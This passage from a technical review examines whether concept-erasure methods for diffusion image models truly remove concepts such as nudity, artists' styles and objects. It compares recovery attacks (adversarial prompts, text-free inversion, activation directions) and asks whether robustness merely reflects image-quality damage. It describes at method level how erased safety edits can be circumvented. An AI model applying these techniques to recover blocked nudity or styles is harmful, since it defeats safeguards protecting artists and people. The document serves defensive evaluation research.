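$$\epsilon_t^{redir} = \frac{z_t^{src} - \alpha_t z^{ref}}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\left(z^{src} - z^{ref}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture. The first term on the right-hand side is the noise that was added, and the second is the difference between the two pictures, so the denoiser learns to treat Van Gogh's brushwork as noise and remove it.

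The denoiser processes the same noisy picture twice, once with its prompt and once with an empty prompt, and both predictions must match this target. A third term keeps the model's predictions on the realistic pictures close to the original model's.

Training without a prompt provides most of the protection against text-free inversion. On its own, it cut the success rate to 2%, but FID rose from 14.0 to 25.3. Training both with and without a prompt cut the success rate to zero, with an FID of 22.0. Adding the third term kept the rate at zero and lowered FID to 14.7.

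The zero under text-free inversion is less impressive than it first appears, because the attack moves through partly noised Van Gogh pictures with an empty prompt, and VisualErase trains on almost exactly the same inputs. The method may have taught the denoiser to recognise the style in a half-finished picture and steer away from it. That would still be avoidance, triggered by the image instead of the prompt. Some of the nudity results fit this reading, because the model occasionally painted a blur over the body.

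The results under the other six attacks are better evidence that the erasure generalises, since VisualErase didn't use adversarial prompts or learned words in training. But Xiang and colleagues didn't try the completion test or add the concept's directions to the model's activations. Either test could show whether the denoiser can still draw what it has learned to remove.

### Adding directions from the original model

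Shi and colleagues added directions of this kind to other erased models. Their audit begins with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog on the same pavement. The researchers run both prompts through the original and erased models and record activity in the parts of the denoiser where the original model responds most strongly to the concept.

Shi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder only on the original model and use it to read both models, so that they can compare the same features before and after erasure. They look for features that reliably separated "cat" from "dog" in the original and no longer do so in the erased model. A few dozen of these, at the strength the original model gave them, make up a direction $v$, which the researchers add to the erased model's activations $h$:

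$$h' = h + \beta v$$

The direction stays the same for every prompt, starting noise, image position and step. The researchers choose the strength $\beta$ on one set of scenes and test it on another. The baseline rate is zero by design.

| Concept | Original model | ESD-x, concept direction (random) | ESD-u, concept direction (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74% (0%) | 10% (0%) |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
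| Truck | 100% | 96% (4%) | 79% (8%) |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% (0%) | 18% (0%) |
| Nudity | 91% | 71% (6%) | 48% (0%) |
| Van Gogh's style | 68% | 12% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Monet's style | 47% | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Seurat's style | 84% | 94% (0%) | 55% (0%) |
| Kirchner's style | 89% | 5% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Pikachu | 100% | 9% (3%) | 3% (0%) |
| ASICS logo | 78% | 9% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Stormtrooper | 100% | 78% (0%) | 50% (0%) |
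| Spider-Man | 100% | 24% (0%) | 4% (0%) |

ESD-u's rate was lower than ESD-x's for 11 of the 13 concepts and equal for bicycles and Monet. The average was 28% for ESD-u and 49% for ESD-x. This agrees with the comparison by Lu and colleagues, which used different tests and separately trained models.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that ESD-x blocks the signal that cross-attention used to pass on but leaves the layers that process it unchanged. Adding the original direction may therefore replace the missing signal. ESD-u has changed many of the layers that process the signal, so the same direction may no longer represent "cat" there. The lower score could therefore come from lost knowledge or from a mismatch between the direction and the edited layers. Ring-A-Bell has the same problem when someone replaces the text encoder.

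In both ESD models, the direction often filled the picture with repeated bicycle frames and pushed out the person in the prompt. A detector counts such a picture as a bicycle even though it recovers the requested scene poorly, so the equal bicycle scores don't show that location made no difference.

The table also shows the audit's most favourable results. Shi and colleagues ran the audit twice for each concept and eraser, choosing the parts of the denoiser by a different rule each time, and the table reports the stronger result. ESD-u met their standard for recovery on five concepts under one rule and on none under the other. When they fixed the settings in advance and tested UCE's cat model on new scenes, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with 76% in the original test. It found none in the 48 pictures made with random directions.

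Human raters counted more successes than the detector did. In a sample from UCE's cat model, three raters judged that 10 of 20 pictures made with the concept direction showed a cat in the scene described in the prompt, compared with one of 20 made with a random direction. In a small test on FLUX with an erased dog breed, the concept direction succeeded 11 times out of 48 and a random direction succeeded eight times, which is not a clear difference.

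Seurat was the only style that came back often. His paintings consist of small dots of colour, and the classifier seems to have responded mainly to the dots. When Shi and colleagues gave the classifier "a pointillist painting" as an alternative label, the share of ESD-x images classified as Seurat fell from 94% to 19%, while the original model's share fell only from 88% to 75%.

Despite the low rates for the other styles, the erasers may not have destroyed them. A simpler direction, the full average difference between the two kinds of prompt with no selection of features, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. It averaged 37% across all the styles, compared with 24% for the selected features on the same models. A style may involve small changes to many features, in which case a direction limited to a few dozen would miss much of it.

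### From recovery to stored knowledge

If an erased model draws a church under one of these tests, the test may have supplied part of the church. The controls limit how much the test can supply, but in different ways.

The untrained network in *TINA+* shows that the corrected search can't rebuild a picture from just any network. A trained network might still rebuild pictures of things it never learned. People use inversion to edit their own photographs, which weren't in the model's training data, and this works because the model has learned about edges, textures, faces and light in general. A picture in Van Gogh's style contains plenty of all these. The penalty doesn't rule out this possibility either, because it measures only the overall length of the noise, and a grid of 16,384 numbers could have the right length and still encode the picture.

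A better control would apply text-free inversion to a concept the original model was never trained on, such as the film character that Pham and colleagues used to check concept inversion. If inversion recovered that character 70% of the time, the 72% recovery rate for Van Gogh after MACE would be very weak evidence that the edited model still contained his style.

In the nudity comparison, SalUn had damaged its model badly (FID had risen to 31.1), and none of the six text attacks recovered any explicit nudity from it. Yet text-free inversion succeeded in 47.5% of cases, slightly more often than on the unedited model. SalUn may have preserved nudity while damaging much else, but it seems at least as likely that reconstructing a given picture requires much less of a model than generating one.

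VisualErase provides some evidence on the other side. Its general image quality is close to normal, yet text-free inversion still fails, so a capable denoiser doesn't guarantee that inversion will succeed. But VisualErase learned to change Van Gogh pictures into something else. A model that had never seen Van Gogh would not have learned to do this, and might rebuild his pictures easily.

The direction in Shi and colleagues' audit supplies much less information about any particular picture, since it is the same for every scene. Recovery averaged 2% across all the models with random directions of the same size, so the size of the push isn't enough to revive the concept. It averaged 4% with directions for a different concept, so pushing toward any meaningful concept isn't enough either. A third control used features that still responded to the concept after erasure. Recovery again averaged 4%,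 compared with 22% for the weakened features in the same set of tests.

All three controls show that the content of the direction matters, but they don't measure how much of that content the erased model still had. The direction could produce the concept when the prompt didn't mention it, so it clearly carries the concept's identity. The model must be able to turn this fixed signal into a whole cat, in the right pose and light for each scene. The results for objects suggest that cross-attention erasers leave much of that ability in place.

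In a side experiment on UCE's cat model, the researchers passed the model's activity through the sparse autoencoder and back without adding any direction, and cats returned in 16% to 34% of cases. The autoencoder isn't neutral, because it was trained on the original model's activity on cat prompts. Still, a disturbance that didn't specifically target cats was sometimes enough to bring them back.

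The noise test by Lu and colleagues adds the least information, because it uses only the ordinary prompt and random noise, with no example picture and no direction from the original model. Choosing the best of several pictures raises the score, but the model must still have drawn the church in one of them. Their mathematical argument for the test assumes that some trace of the concept remains, so it can't show that one does. The results are more convincing. With added noise, the concept appeared in 30.7% of cases for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE. Even standard samplers that add a normal amount of noise at each step produced it in about 13% of cases for ESD-u and 20% for ESD-x, while the deterministic sampler almost never did.

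## Whether greater robustness is only greater damage

A low ASR can mean that the eraser removed the concept, or that it damaged the model so much that few inputs produced a recognisable picture of anything. SalUn's nudity model, for example, resisted all six text attacks in Xiang and colleagues' tests, but it had also lost much of its general image quality.

To state the suspicion exactly, it helps to split the ASR into two factors:

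$$\text{ASR} \approx q \times r$$

Here $q$ is the share of inputs for which the edited model can still draw what the input describes, and $r$ is the share of attacks that would succeed if that general ability were intact. Removing the concept lowers $r$, while general damage lowers $q$. If greater robustness were only greater damage, $r$ would be about the same for every eraser. The ASR would then fall only as FID or another measure of quality got worse, and every badly damaged model would be hard to attack.

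### Robustness and FID across erasers

Zhang and colleagues made the widest comparison, measuring ASR and image quality for AdvUnlearn and eight older erasers. Like SalUn, ScissorHands, one of the eight, uses gradients to find the denoiser weights most closely tied to the concept and concentrates the training on them. Each cell below gives the ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk, then the FID. A dash means Zhang and colleagues left the eraser out of the comparison for that concept.

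| Eraser | Van Gogh's style | Church | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 16.70 | 100%, 16.70 | 100%, 16.70 |
| UCE | 96%, 16.31 | – | 79.58%, 17.10 |
| SPM | 88%, 16.65 | 94%, 16.76 | 91.55%, 17.48 |
| Ablating Concepts | 72%, 17.50 | – | – |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52%, 16.59 | 96%, 16.49 | 97.89%, 16.86 |
| ESD | 36%, 18.71 | 60%, 20.95 | 73.24%, 18.18 |
| SalUn | – | 62%, 17.38 | 11.27%, 33.62 |
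| EraseDiff | – | 52%, 17.46 | 2.11%, 233.31 |
| ScissorHands | – | 6%, 68.02 | 7.04%, 128.53 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2%, 16.96 | 6%, 18.06 | 21.13%, 19.34 |

For churches, ScissorHands and AdvUnlearn both have an ASR of 6%, but their FIDs are 68.02 and 18.06. Damage could easily explain ScissorHands' low ASR but not AdvUnlearn's, because AdvUnlearn's FID is only 1.4 points above the unedited model's. ESD did more damage than AdvUnlearn, yet the attack recovered churches from it ten times as often.

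The Van Gogh results fit the suspicion even less well. AdvUnlearn's ASR is 94 percentage points lower than UCE's, while its FID is only 0.65 points higher. ESD has the worst FID of the six erasers but not the lowest ASR.

Heavy damage doesn't guarantee a low ASR either. On parachutes, ScissorHands was more damaged than AdvUnlearn, with an FID of 55.18 versus 17.78, yet it was easier to attack, with an ASR of 24% versus 14%.

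Damage may still explain some differences within a single method. ESD resisted the attack better on garbage trucks than on churches, and its garbage truck model was also more damaged (FID 24.81). But its tench model, which had the best FID of the four ESD object models (18.12), had a lower ASR than the church and parachute models.

The nudity results give the strongest support to the suspicion that greater robustness is only greater damage. Ranking the eight nudity erasers from highest to lowest ASR gives almost the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest FID, with only UCE and SPM changing places. SalUn has a lower ASR than AdvUnlearn, but its FID is 33.62, about twice the unedited model's. Zhang and colleagues left ScissorHands and EraseDiff out of their main nudity comparison because each model produced similar images whatever the prompt. From these results alone, one might conclude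 that a model must lose a lot of image quality to resist attacks that try to recover nudity.

AEGIS, the denoiser edit by Li and colleagues, shows that greater robustness doesn't have to mean greater damage. It resisted the attack better than SalUn and did less damage than ESD.

The same study also ran AdvUnlearn on the denoiser for other concepts. This version had an ASR of 38% and an FID of 19.42 for Van Gogh, and 58% and 20.32 for churches. The text-encoder version in Zhang and colleagues' table had a lower ASR and a lower FID for both concepts. If AdvUnlearn's robustness came from damage to the model, the more robust version should have been more damaged. However, the two sets of results come from different research groups, so small differences in FID mean little.

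### Trading quality for robustness within one method

The suspicion is more plausible when comparing different strengths of a single eraser. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on AdvUnlearn's preservation penalty from 0.1 to 0.7, the CLIP score improved from 0.282 to 0.300, but the attack success rate (ASR) for nudity rose from 13.18% to 36.63%.

The denoiser version shows the same pattern. Without the penalty, it had an ASR of 43.48% and an FID of 26.48, so some of its gain in robustness over plain ESD may come from worse pictures. Most of the gain disappeared when the penalty restored image quality, as one would expect if damage had contributed to it. This isn't conclusive, because the penalty could also have protected remnants of nudity directly.

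FID can fail to show this trade-off. When Zhang and colleagues varied only the set of prompts to preserve, FID barely changed, but the CLIP score fell each time the ASR did, from 0.301 to 0.290 overall. The more robust versions produced pictures that were about as realistic but matched their prompts less well.

The unedited model's CLIP score is 0.311, and AdvUnlearn's nudity model scored 0.021 lower. EraseDiff's nudity model, which drew much the same picture whatever the prompt, scored 0.180. Judged roughly against that model, AdvUnlearn's loss was about a sixth as large.

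Li and colleagues trace the trade-off to a conflict between two gradients. One, $g_e$, comes from the erasing loss. The other, $g_r$, comes from a penalty on the distance between the edited and original weights. When the two conflict, an erasing step moves the weights further from the original. AEGIS then adjusts the step:

$$\hat{g} = g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

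With $\omega = 1$, this removes exactly the part of the step that would increase the distance and keeps the rest. When there is no conflict, AEGIS applies no penalty. It also increases $\omega$ from 0 during training, so the early steps can be used mainly to erase the concept.

| Version of AEGIS, nudity | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.45% | 17.43 | 0.305 |
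| Without the gradient adjustment | 26.24% | 19.84 | 0.284 |
| With $\omega$ fixed at 1 | 14.08% | 17.31 | 0.308 |
| With AdvUnlearn's original target | 52.11% | 17.54 | 0.305 |

The gradient adjustment improved both robustness and quality. If the low ASR had come from damage, repairing the damage should have raised the ASR. In the last row, changing the target moved the ASR by 44 percentage points but left FID and the CLIP score almost the same.

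Fixing $\omega$ at 1 produced a small trade-off, with slightly better pictures but a higher ASR. It seems that strengthening a given method sacrifices some picture quality for robustness, but that a better method can be more robust at the same quality.

### Lost concepts that FID and CLIP score miss

These conclusions depend on FID and CLIP scores, which can both miss damage to concepts close to the erased one. If a model generated good kitchens for street prompts and good streets for kitchen prompts, its FID would stay the same. Its CLIP score would fall, but the complete loss of one concept might hardly change that score.

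Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, tested harmless concepts that often appear alongside the erased one. They chose people for nudity, stars for Van Gogh's style, and fresh water for tench. They asked each model for the harmless concept and had CLIP pick the best description of the picture from that concept and 80 ordinary objects. The last column below shows how often CLIP picked "person" after nudity was erased.

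| Eraser | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, concept inversion | FID | CLIP score | People recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.51% | 56.82% | 14.12 | 0.314 | 97% |
| ESD | 3.70% | 53.41% | 13.75 | 0.305 | 89% |
| UCE | 3.70% | 44.55% | 14.31 | 0.312 | 83% |
| MACE | 2.47% | 61.82% | 12.70 | 0.293 | 95% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.23% | 65.45% | 15.53 | 0.293 | 36% |
| STEREO | 0.00% | 19.55% | 17.83 | 0.291 | 11% |
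| ReCARE | 0.00% | 11.14% | 13.85 | 0.305 | 94% |

These ASRs are comparable only with each other. Even the unedited model scored just 39.51% under UnlearnDiffAtk, so the test for nudity was much stricter than Zhang and colleagues'.

MACE and AdvUnlearn have the same CLIP score, but CLIP recognised people in 95% of MACE's pictures and only 36% of AdvUnlearn's. FID can be even more misleading. After MACE erased Van Gogh's style, its FID was 12.60, better than the unedited model's, yet CLIP recognised stars in only 5% of the pictures, down from 89%.

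This loss of people suggests a narrower version of the damage hypothesis, which the overall scores can't rule out. A model has to draw a person to draw a nude, so an eraser that suppresses people will also defeat many attacks that try to recover nudity. This explanation is hard to dismiss for STEREO, since CLIP recognised people in only 11% of its pictures.

AdvUnlearn differs because its denoiser is unedited and can still draw people. Its edited text encoder apparently no longer turns an ordinary request for a person into a form the denoiser can use. The damage affects anyone typing a prompt, but it is limited to access to the concept. That damage may also explain part of AdvUnlearn's resistance to adversarial words, because an encoder that handles "person" badly would interfere with many prompts for nudity.

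The new score correlates with counts by human raters at 0.905 across models and concepts. The main exception was STEREO, which often generated figures so degraded that they were barely recognisable. CLIP scored those images lower than the raters did.

A second check, in which Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar network, SigLIP, is less reassuring. They reported that the erasers kept the same order and that AdvUnlearn remained the weakest. But in their table, AdvUnlearn has the highest score, 0.80, and ESD scores below STEREO. Even if the 0.80 is a misprint, the order of the other methods has changed, so the human counts are the better evidence.

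ReCARE, the study's own method, shows that an eraser can resist these attacks without losing the model's ability to draw people. It uses CLIP to find words that match pictures of the erased concept, then drops those too close to the concept and those unrelated to it. During training, it preserves the model's response to the remaining words and, like STEREO, trains against learned words. Compared with STEREO, it had a lower ASR under concept inversion and kept far more of the model's ability to draw people.

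Filtering the word list improved both results. Without it, concept inversion succeeded in 27.05% of cases instead of 11.14%, and CLIP recognised people in 88% of pictures instead of 94%. As with AEGIS, a change that reduced the damage also made the eraser more robust.

### Losses among similar objects

The problem isn't limited to concepts that appear together. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built 5,056 prompts for *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, using 79 everyday objects and combinations of size, colour and material, such as "a small red wooden car". Erasing "car" should also remove red cars but leave buses alone. The researchers generated four pictures per prompt for each of six erasers and used CLIP to check what the pictures showed.

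The unedited model generated 92.17% of the concepts that erasure was supposed to leave intact. After erasure, the figure was 66.85% for UCE and between 53.30% and 57.62% for ESD, SPM, MACE, RECE and AdvUnlearn. The losses were greatest among concepts closely related to the erased one. For instance, after "blue couch" was erased, the models could no longer generate a blue chair.

These losses are much larger than we would expect from the general scores. SPM preserved the fewest concepts here, but in Zhang and colleagues' object tests its FID and CLIP scores nearly matched the unedited model's.

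Greater damage didn't bring more complete erasure. RECE removed the most, with 23.08% of erased concepts still appearing, and preserved more than any method except UCE. SPM and ESD removed the least and also preserved the least. Saha and colleagues didn't run adversarial attacks on these models, so the results are evidence only about ordinary erasure. Still, if erasers suppressed their targets mainly through damage, we would see the opposite pattern.

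The choice of component doesn't seem to determine the damage either. AdvUnlearn and MACE edit different parts of the model but preserved almost the same share of concepts (54.90% and 55.47%). UCE edits the same matrices as MACE but preserved 11 percentage points more.

Erasure also made the models more likely to give an attribute to the wrong object. Given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, an edited model might leave out the bench and draw a wooden bird. According to CLIP, the attribute was on the wrong object in 35.01% of the unedited model's pictures and in 52.14% to 61.09% after erasure. Such pictures can still look good, so FID is unlikely to detect the mistake.

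### A narrower edit to cross-attention

Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, tried to limit such losses while editing only the keys and values in cross-attention. For an erased concept $p_e$ and a broader concept $p_g$, such as "Barack Obama" and "person", their method uses two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{push} = \max\big(\text{sim}(Wp_e, W_0p_e) - m_1,\,0\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{pull} = \max\!\left(m_2 - \frac{\text{sim}(Wp_e, W_0p_g)}{\text{sim}(W_0p_e, W_0p_g)},\,0\right)$$

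$W_0$ and $W$ are the original and edited matrices, and $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The first loss pushes the concept away from its old representation until the similarity between the two falls to $m_1$. ESD and UCE have no such stopping point. The second loss keeps at least a fraction $m_2$ of the concept's original similarity to the broader concept.

To measure damage, the researchers compared each edited model's pictures with the original model's pictures for the same prompts, using CMMD, a newer alternative to FID. Lower is better. These are the results for nudity:

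| Eraser | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, concept inversion | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |
| Push–Pull | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |

Under concept inversion, damage predicts robustness poorly. DUO uses preference training to make the model denoise pictures of the concept less accurately. It was slightly more robust than STEREO, and its CMMD was less than a twentieth of STEREO's. Push–Pull was far more robust than ESD and UCE and did the least damage of all.

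The results under UnlearnDiffAtk are less encouraging. Among the three methods with the lowest ASRs, robustness and damage both increased from Push–Pull to DUO to STEREO. Push–Pull did well under the other attack, but UnlearnDiffAtk raised its rate from 8% to 83%, a recovered share of 82%, so its edit did little to stop adversarial words.

For nudity, Chatthee and colleagues measured damage only on everyday captions. For celebrities and artists, they also tested similar concepts, such as Will Smith after erasing Barack Obama. They varied each eraser's strength where they could and compared the resulting curves, which is much more informative than comparing one arbitrary setting per method. Push–Pull had the best trade-off, but the curves measure erasure under plain prompts and don't show how damage to similar concepts changes as resistance to attacks increases.

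### Changing only the starting noise

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), from the group behind BEAP, come closer to separating robustness from both damage and location. They kept the erasers' losses the same and changed only the starting noises used in training.

An eraser normally trains on pictures from random starting noises. Once the erasure begins to work, most of those noises no longer produce the concept, so training on them contributes little. The new method generates 20 pictures at each update and has a classifier score how strongly each shows the concept. It then trains on the four with the highest scores, giving each the weight

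$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{\hat{Z} + \gamma}$$

where $A_i$ is the picture's score, $\hat{Z}$ is the average over all 20, and $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The researchers tested the nudity models on 200 prompts, with 20 new starting noises for each prompt. The table shows how many of the resulting 4,000 pictures a separate detector found nudity in. They measured CLIP scores on prompts close to the erased concept, with the explicit words removed, so "a nude person" became "a person".

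| Eraser | Pictures with nudity | FID | CLIP score on nearby prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 → 201 | 18.49 → 18.32 | 0.2214 → 0.2230 |
| ACE | 491 → 60 | 18.45 → 18.97 | 0.2357 → 0.2428 |
| EAP | 1,142 → 638 | 16.70 → 17.75 | 0.2358 → 0.2341 |
| Receler | 693 → 326 | 18.66 → 17.27 | 0.2372 → 0.2435 |

ESD's failures fell by 61%, and both its quality scores improved slightly. Receler also improved on every measure. ACE's FID worsened, but its CLIP score improved. EAP got worse on both quality measures, so damage could have contributed to its lower failure rate.

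These were ordinary prompts, but the new sampling also lowered the ASR of all four erasers under UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell. For ESD, at least, added damage probably doesn't explain the improvement. The object tests support this, since accuracy on the nine other classes rose from 70.7% to 71.5% while accuracy on the erased class stayed at about 1%.

The edited component can't explain the improvement either, since each eraser trained the same weights before and after the change. The paper's main text describes ESD only as an edit to the denoiser, without specifying ESD-x or ESD-u, so the result isn't evidence for editing one set of layers over another. It does show that the choice of training examples can greatly change a model's robustness, even when the loss function and the set of edited weights stay the same.

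The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the new version generates and scores 20 pictures for every update and its classifier gives it information about nudity that ordinary ESD doesn't have. Komaei Koma and colleagues also didn't undo ESD's earlier damage, as the CLIP score on nearby prompts remained well below the unedited model's 0.2471.

### What a fair test would match

No comparison of components controls for all of these differences. One of AdvUnlearn's two versions may have been tuned better than the other, and some of the VisualErase models were damaged more than others. Lu and colleagues compared ESD models that were better matched, but none of them had an edited text encoder.

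A fair test would separately train cross-attention, the rest of the denoiser, the whole denoiser and the text encoder, using the same erasing loss, preservation penalty and training examples each time. The loss would need to suit all four. For instance, an objective based on an empty prompt gives a text encoder little to learn about the concept.

To equalise the effort, each component should get the same computing time and the same number of attempts to find good settings. Matching the number of training steps wouldn't be enough, because the denoiser has about seven times as many weights as the text encoder, and a learning rate that suits one may ruin the other. The researchers should choose the settings on one group of concepts and attacks and report results on another.

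They would then train each version at several strengths and plot its recovered share against its damage. Comparing the curves at equal damage would show whether a component has an advantage or was just edited more strongly. The damage measure would have to cover similar objects and concepts that often appear with the target, as well as FID and CLIP scores. Two versions with the same FID wouldn't be equally damaged if one could no longer draw people. The attacks should include adversarial words, learned words and tests without text, each run against the edited model itself.

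The most direct way to test the damage hypothesis would be to compare against a control model with the same damage but no erasure of the target. Researchers could erase an unrelated concept from the same component until the quality scores matched, then attack both models to recover churches. If the control still generated churches 90% of the time and the church-erased model did so 10% of the time, general damage would explain very little of the difference. A first version of this test would need no new training. The ScissorHands model with garbage trucks erased has an FID of 67.76, almost the same as the 68.02 of the model with churches erased, so researchers could prompt it for a church.
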